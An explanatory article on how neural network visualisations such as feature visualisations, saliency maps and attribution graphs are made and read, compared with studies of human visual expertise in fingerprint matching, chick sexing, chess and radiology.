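# Expertise in interpreting neural network visualisations and its limits

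## The images and the claims drawn from them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "labrador retriever", through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the details of that arithmetic by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nothing in the finished network explains what each weight is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training. Much of it relies on pictures that researchers make from a trained network, such as heat maps, synthetic images, sets of examples and diagrams. A person, here called the reader, looks at these pictures and gives an interpretation, which is a statement of what the network is doing.

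Each of these pictures combines values taken directly from the network with investigators' decisions about what to show and how to show it. A reader who cannot tell the two apart may attribute to the network something that the investigators introduced.

### Units and activations

Each layer of a network consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer before. In many image networks, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation, a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Nearly every image of a network's interior starts from a record of which inputs raise a unit's activation.

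Convolutional networks, a standard design for processing photographs, apply the same detectors at every position in the picture. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer's output as a cube of numbers, in which two axes give the position in the picture and the third gives the channel, or detector. "Unit" can refer to a single neuron at one position or to a whole channel. The paper's example network is GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Much of the literature on single units, including those that respond to dogs, concerns this network.

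### Images of a single unit

An activation map shows where in one photograph a unit is active, and how strongly. To make one, a program runs the photograph through the network, stretches the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the photograph and lays it on top. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) added a cut-off. For each unit, they found the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across a whole dataset, and they kept only the regions above that value. The grid is measured, but the people making the map choose how to stretch it, where to set the cut-off and what colour scale to use, if any. A cut-off that keeps only one position in 200 hides the unit's moderate activations.

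For dataset examples, the program runs thousands of images through the network, ranks them by the unit's activation and displays the top few. But the designer chooses the image collection, how many images to display and whether to include those that activate the unit least. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares layouts with one image and with nine, with and without the least activating images, because published work uses all of these layouts. Real photographs also contain much besides what activates the unit. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) shows a unit whose top patches appear to have little in common. When Zeiler and Fergus projected the unit's activity back onto the pixels, they found that it came from the grass behind the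 objects.

A feature visualisation is generated without photographs. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts with an image x of random noise. The gradient ∂a/∂x gives the direction in which changing all the pixels together raises the unit's activation, a, fastest. The program repeatedly updates the image by x ← x + η·∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size. The resulting image activates the unit very strongly.

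Without further constraints, an image optimised to activate a unit is close to unreadable. It fills with fine-grained patterns that excite the unit strongly but in which a person recognises little. Designers therefore add regularisers, which are extra penalties or steps that make the image look more natural. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, which suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Others jitter, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these small changes build up. The most photographic results come from restricting the search to images that are realistic according to a separately trained model, but then it may be unclear what came from the unit and what from the other model.

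The researcher also chooses the target, which can be one neuron, a channel, a whole layer or an output class. For a class, maximising the probability and maximising the raw score give different results. An optimiser can raise the probability of "dog" by removing evidence for every other class, so *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising the raw class score.

An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems describes a second loop around the first, in which researchers adjust the procedure, look at the pictures and keep the adjustments that make the pictures easier to understand. By that argument, feature visualisations are good for exploration but cannot confirm that units learn human-intelligible features, because the researchers selected for intelligibility. How far regularisers pull an image away from what the unit computes is a separate, empirical question.

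### Saliency maps

A saliency map, or attribution map, looks much like an activation map but concerns the network's output instead of one unit. It marks the parts of an input that get the credit for a result. The original version, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, starts with an easy case. If the score for class c were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give that pixel's importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ one can approximate it by one:

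S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

A pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would move the class score a lot.

Later methods with the same name compute other things. *CE-FAM* (2025), a paper on concept-based explanation, sorts them into methods that propagate the class score back to the pixels, methods that combine activation maps, and methods that alter the input and observe the output. Grad-CAM combines activation maps, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it in three steps: taking the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel of a chosen layer, averaging it over all positions to get one weight per channel, then adding up the weighted channels and keeping only the positive part. RISE alters the input by hiding parts of the image behind many masks, and weights each mask by the score that the masked image receives.

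The choice of method is the biggest design decision, and each method involves smaller ones. Grad-CAM requires the user to choose a layer, and its last step discards evidence against the class. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline image to compare the input with. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction. Even a map that highlights the right location doesn't show which feature there the model used. A bright patch over a dog's face could mean that the model relied on the eyes, the fur or the colour.

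### Polysemantic units, sparse features and graphs

Single-unit images work best when a unit responds to one thing, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) considers whether the unit picks up some subtle property that cats and cars share, but rejects the idea because the unit's synthetic images show whiskered cat faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. A unit that responds to dog heads facing left or right is not polysemantic, because those are two views of one thing.

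Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading a feature over many units. This can work if the features involved rarely occur together. In one layer of InceptionV1 they found a fairly pure car detector. The next layer spreads the car feature over a number of units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone looking at the images that activate one of these units most strongly may therefore see only dogs, even though the unit also carries part of the signal for cars.

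Individual units are still more useful to examine than random mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, which replaced every unit with a mixture without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Well-chosen mixtures, however, might be better than individual units.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such mixtures. It is a second network, trained to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few parts from a very large set. Given a vector of activations a, it computes feature strengths f = max(0, Wa + b) and a reconstruction â = Df + c. In a common version, training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ·Σf, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Each column of D is a feature, meaning a direction in the first network's activations. Researchers usually display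 a language model's feature as a page of text passages that activate it strongly, with shading on the words where it is active and often a short label. The activations are measured, but researchers choose the number of features, the penalty λ, the text collection and how passages are selected, and the label is already an interpretation by a person or another model.

The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on a single prompt, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature influences later features and, finally, the output. To make these influences add up, researchers compute them in a substitute for the network, which uses sparse features in place of part of the original computation and keeps the attention pattern (which words draw on which) fixed. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, say a graph has 600 to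 5,000 features for a short factual prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They cite a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

Readers usually see a much smaller version of the graph. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Birardi and Paulo's graph held 1,182 features. A public version annotated by hand keeps 21 of them, in five named groups, and about 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through those groups. People choose the pruning threshold, the groups and the names, and the names can mislead. One feature in the graph was active on the word "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", most strongly on the "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that it helps the model produce the word "capital".

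### Four levels of claim

Suppose a unit's top nine photographs and its synthetic image all show dog faces. A reader would naturally say "This is the dog-face unit," which combines four different claims.

| Level | Example | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The picture contains dog faces. | The image alone |
| Activation claim | The unit responds to dog faces. | What raises the unit's activation, over all inputs |
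| Causal claim | Covering the face will lower the unit's activation. | The effect of a change to the input or network |
| Mechanism claim | The unit combines earlier snout and ear detectors. | The computation behind the activation |

A description of the images can be checked by looking again or asking a second person. Bau and colleagues did roughly this. They showed online raters 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units that raters had already found interpretable, a second group accepted 91% of the human-written labels in the highest convolutional layer. This is solid agreement about what the patches contain, but it is not evidence about any image outside the 15.

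The activation claim covers every input, so testing it requires inputs that weren't used to make the picture. Dog faces new to the reader should activate the unit, and things that merely accompany dog faces should not. *Feature Visualization* describes a case where the second condition fails. The synthetic image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a shows eyes under downward curves, and a reader might well infer that the unit responds to the tops of dog heads. The researchers then generated several images that were optimised to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, which made fur texture look like the better explanation. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and they included a spoon similar enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the unit.

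Bau and colleagues measured how well a unit matches a concept by comparing the regions where the unit exceeds its cut-off with the regions that people had labelled with the concept. They divided the area of overlap by the combined area of both sets of regions, with each area summed over the dataset. They counted the unit as a detector for the concept when this ratio exceeded 0.04. That threshold is lenient, but the ranking of networks held up under others. The method can only match units to concepts that people have labelled. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, one early unit correlates best with the label "cat" but appears to detect whiskers that point left.

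Testing the causal claim requires changing something. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian and recorded, for each position, the total activation of the strongest unit in the top convolutional layer. When the square covered the dog's face, both this activation and the network's probability for "pomeranian" dropped. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In another of their photographs, however, the strongest unit responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog. A causal claim therefore has to specify which effect it means, since "covering the face lowers the unit's activation" and "covering the face changes the label" need separate tests.

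Olah and colleagues argue that a feature visualisation establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation. This is true of the synthetic image, but it still takes an experiment like the one with the grey square to find out whether the face causes the activation in an ordinary photograph that also contains a body and a lawn.

A mechanism claim describes how a network gets from input to activation, and the same pictures can fit more than one mechanism. The network could, for example, detect dog heads from any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues expected something like this but found a more orderly arrangement when they read the weights between units. A positive weight means that an earlier unit excites a later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for heads facing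 left and heads facing right, each inhibiting the other, and then merges them into units that respond to both. Their summary of the parts lists eyes, snout, fur and tongue but not ears, which a reader guessing from the photographs would probably have included.

Weights are the right kind of evidence for claims at this level, but reading them is also interpretation. A stronger test is to predict the effect of editing them. For curve detectors, a simpler family of units, the same researchers set all the weights by hand according to their theory and got units that behaved much like the originals. They left the editing test for the dog-head circuit to later work, and they acknowledged that more direct pathways bypass its left and right branches.

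### The reader and the image

When an interpretation turns out wrong, the fault may lie with the reader or with the image. Expertise here means reproducibly better performance than other people on representative tasks with a known answer. Years of experience, confidence and agreement with colleagues are not substitutes for that performance. An image is faithful if it corresponds to what the network computes, whether or not it looks plausible. Even the best reader cannot recover information that was left out when the image was made, and a less skilled reader can still miss what a faithful image shows.

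A single score reflects both the images and the reader's skill, but comparisons can separate them. Borowski and colleagues showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They compared synthetic reference images with natural ones, and readers who had experience with such networks with readers who did not. Both comparisons tested activation claims, using new photographs from the extremes of each unit's range, so they do not measure skill at causal or mechanism claims.

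## Expert perception in other visual fields

Psychologists have tested visual skill in people who compare fingerprints, sort newly hatched chicks by sex, play chess and read mammograms (breast X-rays). In each field, researchers can establish the right answer without relying on anyone's visual judgement, so they can score people's answers.

One definition of expertise is reproducibly better performance than other people's on representative tasks with known answers. Requiring reproducible results rules out a lucky run, and comparison with other people shows whether the task needs training. The tasks must resemble the real work, or a good result may not carry over to it, and the answers must not depend on the test-takers' opinions. Outside the laboratory, people usually judge expertise by signs that are easier to observe, such as years in the job, a confident manner and the agreement of colleagues.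 Research on fingerprint examiners suggests that these signs track accuracy only loosely.

### Fingerprint examiners

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, an accidental and often smudged mark from a crime scene, with a clearer print from a known person. Software can search a database for similar prints, but a person decides whether two prints come from the same finger. According to *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching* (Thompson and Tangen, 2014), examiners gave such evidence in court for about a hundred years without formal data on their accuracy. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* reports that some people claimed the method had a zero error rate when experienced examiners used it.

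Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, tested 37 qualified examiners from five police organisations against 37 undergraduates. Each person judged 36 pairs of prints, each pairing a simulated crime-scene print with a full print. In 12 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. Another 12 paired similar prints from different people, found by searching Australia's national database for close matches. The remaining 12 paired prints from different people at random. *Fingerprinting Error Rates Down Under* (2012), a commentary posted on a forensic science and law blog, gives the results.

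| Pair | Error | Examiners | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Judged different | 7.88% | 25.45% |
| Different fingers, similar prints | Judged the same | 0.68% | 55.18% |
| Different fingers, random prints | Judged the same | 0% | 22.97% |

The gap is widest for the lookalikes, where the students got more than half wrong and the examiners made three errors in 444 judgements. Thompson and Tangen conclude that an examiner's skill lies mainly in telling apart prints that are very similar but don't match. According to the blog commentary, motivation could explain some of the gap, because the students received course credit for taking part and had little reason to think hard about 36 comparisons. Everyone also had to choose between "same" and "different", whereas examiners can call a real case inconclusive.

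In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each from a pool of 744. They chose the different-finger pairs from difficult near-matches in an FBI database covering more than 58 million people. The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. They missed true matches much more often, wrongly excluding 7.5% of the same-finger pairs they compared. A later study of palm prints with 226 examiners had a similar imbalance, with 0.7% false matches and 9.5% false exclusions, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*.

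The examiners in the study by Ulery and colleagues had a median of ten years' experience, but those with more years did not score significantly better on correct matches, correct exclusions or false exclusions. Years in the job are therefore a poor guide to which of two qualified people is more accurate, although with only about 100 pairs per person, individual scores were noisy enough to hide a weak relationship. Everyone in the sample was already a working examiner, and the contrast with the Australian students suggests that people learn a great deal before they reach that point.

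Confidence was more informative, though far from reliable. Examiners' ratings of difficulty predicted well whether an exclusion was correct, but they had rated 13 of the 450 false exclusions very easy or obvious. In the test, 85% of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, yet 65% said they weren't aware of having made one since their training. Forensic examiners also seem to have little to go on when they estimate error rates for their field. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* summarises a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which some called a false match impossible and 79% could cite no source for their estimate.

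Even a measured error rate can overstate an examiner's skill. One examiner in the study made no false exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5% of the different-finger pairs and identified only 16% of the same-finger pairs. This person avoided mistakes mostly by not reaching conclusions. The error rate also differs from the chance that a particular conclusion is wrong, which depends on the mix of cases. About 59% of the comparisons in the main analysis were of same-finger pairs. Examiners excluded only 7.5% of these pairs, but 11% of all exclusions were wrong. That share would have been lower if most pairs had come from different fingers.

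In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 fingerprint examiners, each on 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive rather than reversing.

### Chick sexing and a unanimous mistake

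Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females before paying to feed them, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. Professional chick sexers open the chick's vent and look at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. They look for about half a second and sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour, with over 98% accuracy. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), in many cases they say they have no idea how they decide.

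In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) investigated what chick sexers see. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 photographs. Inside the circles, male genital beads bulged outwards, and female ones were flat or curved inwards. Biederman and Shiffrar put this simple contrast into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read.

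Students and academics with no experience of the task first sorted the pictures by intuition and got 60.5% right. Half of them then read an instruction sheet and scored 84% on a second attempt. The others tried again without instructions and fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so the gain did not come from seeing the pictures twice. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%. After instruction, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores across the 18 pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

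The test was not representative of chick sexing, so the result doesn't make the novices better at the job. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. After weighting each picture by how common its type is, Biederman and Shiffrar put expected accuracy at 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. A professional with a live chick can also press on the bead and watch it change shape, and the novices had not learned to handle a chick. The experiment does show that one cue, which a page of text and sketches could convey, accounted for much of the visual skill. None of the professionals remembered seeing such sketches in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work.

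All five professionals called one of the female birds male. The photograph showed the bead from an angle at which a hollow could look like a bulge, so they applied a sound rule to a misleading image. If expertise were measured by agreement with other experts, their answer would count as right and a novice who said "female" would be marked wrong. Because the professionals had all learned the same rule and were looking at the same picture, their agreement was little more evidence than one professional's answer.

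In a study by Ulery and colleagues, 18 examiners saw a same-finger pair whose reference print was badly distorted. Fifteen excluded the pair, meaning they judged that the prints came from different fingers, and none identified it. Shared errors like this make a second opinion less useful. The examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of same-finger pairs, where the total includes pairs they set aside because the latent print was unusable. If these errors were spread evenly over the pairs, the probability that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair would be 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.3%. The researchers estimated it at 0.85%, based on how the errors clustered. A second examiner would still catch most mistakes, but is least likely to help with images that mislead nearly everyone.

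### What changes with training

The instruction sheet taught novices one contrast, but professional chick sexers also learn many exceptions. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five sexers, who said they took about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, which was above 99%. Much of the later learning concerned rare types of bead in which the usual contrast was hard to see. One sexer estimated that there were 45 types for each sex. Sexers therefore learn to divide "male" and "female" into finer categories, some of which have their own cues.

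Chess players also seem to learn a large stock of patterns. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. According to Chase and Simon, the master saw familiar groups, or chunks, where the beginner saw separate pieces. If short-term memory has room for about five items and a master can recall 20 or more pieces, each item must hold four or five of them. The players also put pieces down in quick bursts separated by longer pauses, which fits this account.

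Training also changes where people look. Less experienced readers have to examine most of an X-ray to find a lesion, but radiologists quickly settle on the problem area. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites a study in which radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within their first second of viewing a mammogram. Novice chick sexers also have trouble knowing where to look. The bead is a small part of a confusing picture, so the instruction sheet began by explaining how to find it.

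Experienced radiologists often report that an image looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. To test this, researchers show mammograms for a fraction of a second and measure performance with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here, H is the share of abnormal images the reader calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images the reader calls abnormal, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. A reader who guesses has equal H and F, so d′ is zero. A reader who calls 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal images abnormal has a d′ of about 1.

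*The Gist of the Abnormal* (Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues, 2013) compared how well radiologists and novices could detect abnormalities in briefly shown mammograms. *Finding cancer in mammograms* reports that the radiologists' d′ was about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds, while the novices did no better than chance. However, the radiologists could not reliably locate the abnormalities. They did no better than chance when they saw an image for half a second and then had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline.

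Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested what radiologists pick up in such a brief look. Radiologists still beat chance when they saw only one breast, so they were not relying only on a mismatch between left and right. Dense tissue was also an unlikely cue, because ratings of density had almost no correlation with ratings of abnormality. With intact images, the radiologists' d′ was 1.06. It fell to 0.26 when the researchers blurred the images to remove fine detail, but did not fall significantly when they kept only the fine detail. This suggests that radiologists were responding to the texture of the tissue.

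The texture seems to differ from normal even far from the tumour. Radiologists could distinguish normal cases from cancer cases when they saw only the patient's other breast, which had no visible lesion. They could also do this with small patches of lesion-free tissue, although d′ was only 0.33 to 0.40. Each patch covered about an eighth of a breast. Combining eight independent patches would multiply d′ by √8, giving roughly 0.9 to 1.1, so weak signals spread over the breast could account for the radiologists' performance on whole images.

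Other researchers argue that a glance does carry information about location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* cites an earlier experiment by the same group in which breast-screening radiologists could detect and locate a mass after a quarter of a second. In the paper's own experiment, which showed chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, nodules irrelevant to the task drew radiologists' attention to their location, but did not do so for people without medical training. The type of abnormality may explain some of the difference between the two research groups' results, since a compact mass is easier to point to than a subtle distortion.

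These first impressions are weak and inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated mammograms after half a second on two separate occasions. Agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 13 of the 39 agreed with their own earlier ratings at a level of 0.6 or above. So although radiologists as a group can beat chance, any one radiologist's first impression of a particular image is unreliable. The skill does depend on training, though. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that people without training stayed at chance even with unlimited time to look at the mammograms.

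Fingerprint examiners can also work with very little information. Thompson and Tangen added enough visual noise to pairs of prints to hide the small ridge details that examiners normally cite. The 13 examiners still judged 87.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for 30 novices. In another experiment, examiners outperformed novices after seeing a pair for only two seconds. Thompson and Tangen take this as evidence that much of the skill comes from rapid comparison with remembered prints. Examiners usually explain their decisions as careful analysis of details, but like the chick sexers, they may not know exactly what they are responding to.

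It is less clear whether examiners learn to see a print as a whole. *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Examiners* (2010), a review, concludes that experience leads them to do this with upright prints. If so, turning the prints upside down would probably impair examiners' performance, just as it makes faces much harder to recognise. Thompson and Tangen found no such effect. They suggest that comparing prints side by side may rely too little on memory to be a good test of the idea.

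### The narrowness of expert skill

When Chase and Simon placed the same pieces at random on the chessboard, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on positions from real games. An experiment with only three players could easily have missed a small difference, and pooled results from other experiments show that strong players do somewhat better on random boards. But the main advantage depended on patterns that occur in chess. The master even had trouble with some real positions, complaining that they looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces.

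The fingerprint examiners' skill was also narrow, so years of experience with a type of image evidently do not improve every ability that involves it. The examiners were much better than novices at comparing two prints, but their long-term memory for prints was no better, and both groups performed at around chance when recognising prints they had seen earlier.

Skilled readers can also miss things that are in plain view. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can indicate cancer. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although they scrolled past it more than four times on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. Eye tracking showed that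 most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. All of them saw it when the researchers showed them the scan again.

The radiologists were still much better than untrained volunteers at finding signs of cancer, and none of the volunteers noticed the gorilla. By contrast, when Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint for *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen think this is probably a result of expertise, because analysts have learned to ignore whatever doesn't help them compare prints. Ignoring what seems irrelevant is useful only when the expert is right about what is relevant. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers experiments in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass, and notes that finding one abnormality can make radiologists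 less likely to notice another.

Information that isn't in the image can also sway experts. Thompson and Tangen cite several studies in which information about the suspect, the police's suspicions or other parts of the case affected examiners' judgements of fingerprints. An examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed might therefore report a match with more confidence than the prints justify, and a colleague who also knows of the confession might agree. For the same reason, a second opinion is worth more when the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided.

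### Answers from outside the image

Each of these experiments relies on an answer that does not come from the picture. Chick sexers who disagreed about a bird would cut it open and examine its sex organs. At one hatchery in the 1960s, they earned one cent for each correctly sexed chick and lost 35 cents for each mistake, so they had good reason to find out how accurate they were. Fingerprint researchers collect prints from known fingers. Chase and Simon could compare a player's reconstruction with the original board. In the mammogram studies, the answer was whether the patient had cancer. Radiologists could not have established this by agreeing about the images of the opposite breast, because those images showed no visible lesion.

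Experts may be able to check their judgements against a known correct answer in a test, but not in everyday work. In a criminal case, nobody can look up which finger left the latent print, so an examiner may never learn about a mistake. This makes it harder to improve through practice, because improvement depends partly on regular feedback. Without an outside check, experts can also come to agree on something that isn't there, as some astronomers did about canals on Mars.

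People who interpret neural network visualisations can check claims about activations and causal effects by running the network again and measuring the result. Claims about mechanism are harder to check, because even someone who can inspect every weight may not know what computation the weights carry out.

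## How people learn to read network images

People learn to read network images largely by looking at a great many of them, and how much that teaches them depends on whether they later find out if their readings were right. Psychologists who study expertise think such feedback strongly influences whether years of practice make people better at a job or only more sure of themselves. Chick sexers, for example, can check their answers, but fingerprint examiners working on real cases usually can't.

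### When practice produces skill

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose snap judgements were often good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to explain why their findings conflicted, and they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must provide cues that reliably indicate what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and chess players meet both conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters get plenty of practice, but few of the cues they see reliably predict anything.

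Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide, because an intuition based on a false pattern can feel just like one based on skill. A person may be an expert at only part of a job. Auditors, for instance, may judge unpaid customer accounts well but be bad at noticing signs of fraud. A reader of network images could likewise judge activation claims well and mechanism claims poorly, and feel equally sure of both.

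Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, compared studies that had found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters, grain inspectors and photo interpreters, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. Shanteau attributed the difference to the tasks. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems recurred, when they could break a problem into parts, and when they got feedback. Because this is a pattern across a couple of dozen occupations rather than an experiment, it can't show which of these features matters most. Reading network images resembles the favourable group in most respects. A trained network is a thing that doesn't change and that a reader can take apart, although it is less clear whether readers get feedback.

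Feedback can also be quick and misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and "wicked" if it teaches people the wrong lesson. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which hospital patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue with unwashed hands, and many fell ill because he had infected them, which seemed to confirm his skill. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the idea more exact by comparing the situation in which people learn with the one in which they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match and wicked if people learn from a biased or incomplete sample.

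### How readers of network images learn

Most of what is known about how people learn to read network images comes from their own accounts. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, led interpretability research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) showed an audience some synthetic images of units and said the images were not decisive evidence of what the units do. He compared them to variable names in a computer program. Most people can't tell from the label "4c447" that the unit detects cars, so a picture makes a better name. Olah didn't need the picture because he had spent so long with the model that he knew the unit by its number.

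Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They came to believe that the typical neuron, or failing that some other direction in the network's activations, is understandable. Many neurons puzzled them at first. One group responded to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, a combination that often occurs where an object stands in front of a blurred background. They called these neurons high-low frequency detectors. Nobody on the team had expected them, but they found a whole family, each with a different orientation. Someone who has learned this category can recognise a new member quickly, much as a trained chick sexer recognises the rare types of bead.

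Readers also learn to compare different kinds of image. For a unit that Olah and colleagues believe detects dog heads from any angle, the synthetic image has a geometry that no real dog could have. Experienced readers know that optimisation often produces impossible arrangements, so they look at the parts, whereas a newcomer might conclude that the unit detects nothing coherent. They then use dataset examples to check whether the unit responds to dog heads in ordinary photographs, and whether it also responds to something else.

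A large part of this skill is knowing what the method itself adds to an image, and even the people who build the methods only partly know this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in a survey of research on attribution graphs, describe how small language models find a rhyme for "bent". Some of the features involved promote words ending in "-nt", and others promote words ending in "-en" or "-es". The model may combine several imperfect rules, or a second network, which researchers train to find features, may have split one rule into several pieces. Lindsey and colleagues say it is not yet clear which, so experts cannot yet teach students to reliably tell this kind of artefact from a finding.

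Readers can quickly test a guess about what a neuron in a language model responds to. Olah describes two feature browsers, Microscope for image networks and Lexiscope, an internal tool, for language models. Both display dataset examples for each unit. With language models he can also edit a passage and watch a neuron's activation change as he types, which he says is impossible with image models. A reader who thinks a neuron responds to the phrase "would not" can type "would", "could not" and "wouldn't" and see within seconds whether the activations fit the guess. Anyone can run a similar test on many sparse autoencoder features using Neuronpedia, a public website.

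Newcomers also learn from colleagues and public material. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by two of the company's researchers, wrote the software that made attribution graphs publicly available in 2025. Beginners can watch a two-part video series called *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, and Olah refers people to an annotated reading list by the researcher Neel Nanda. By the time of the survey by Lindsey and colleagues, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Anthropic released the software with a set of graphs that its staff had not yet analysed, and invited others to find interesting circuits in them. Learners therefore have plenty of graphs to practise on, but no established answers to check their readings against.

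*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes how five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability were taught to use a browser for the features of a small model that sorts news articles by topic. Each student had a two-hour video call, which began with a tutorial and practice questions to check that they could use the tool and understand its charts. The student then spent 30 minutes exploring a model with 6,144 features, followed by an interview. The researchers collected the students' opinions of the tool but did not score their interpretations of the model.

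The students still had trouble testing themselves. The browser showed only a few words around each activation, and a feature's activation can depend on words outside that snippet. A student who copied a snippet into the test box could therefore get a different result from the one the browser showed. The students struggled to reproduce the behaviour of some features at all. Kerrigan and colleagues conclude that users need better ways to evaluate their own understanding of a feature.

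### Two hours for one graph

Attribution graphs take longer to read than single features. Birardi and Paulo cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt, which comes from the first part of *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a video panel with Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. A companion post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, attributes the estimate to the same recording. The estimate is therefore a remark from a conversation among practitioners, not the result of a timed study of readers.

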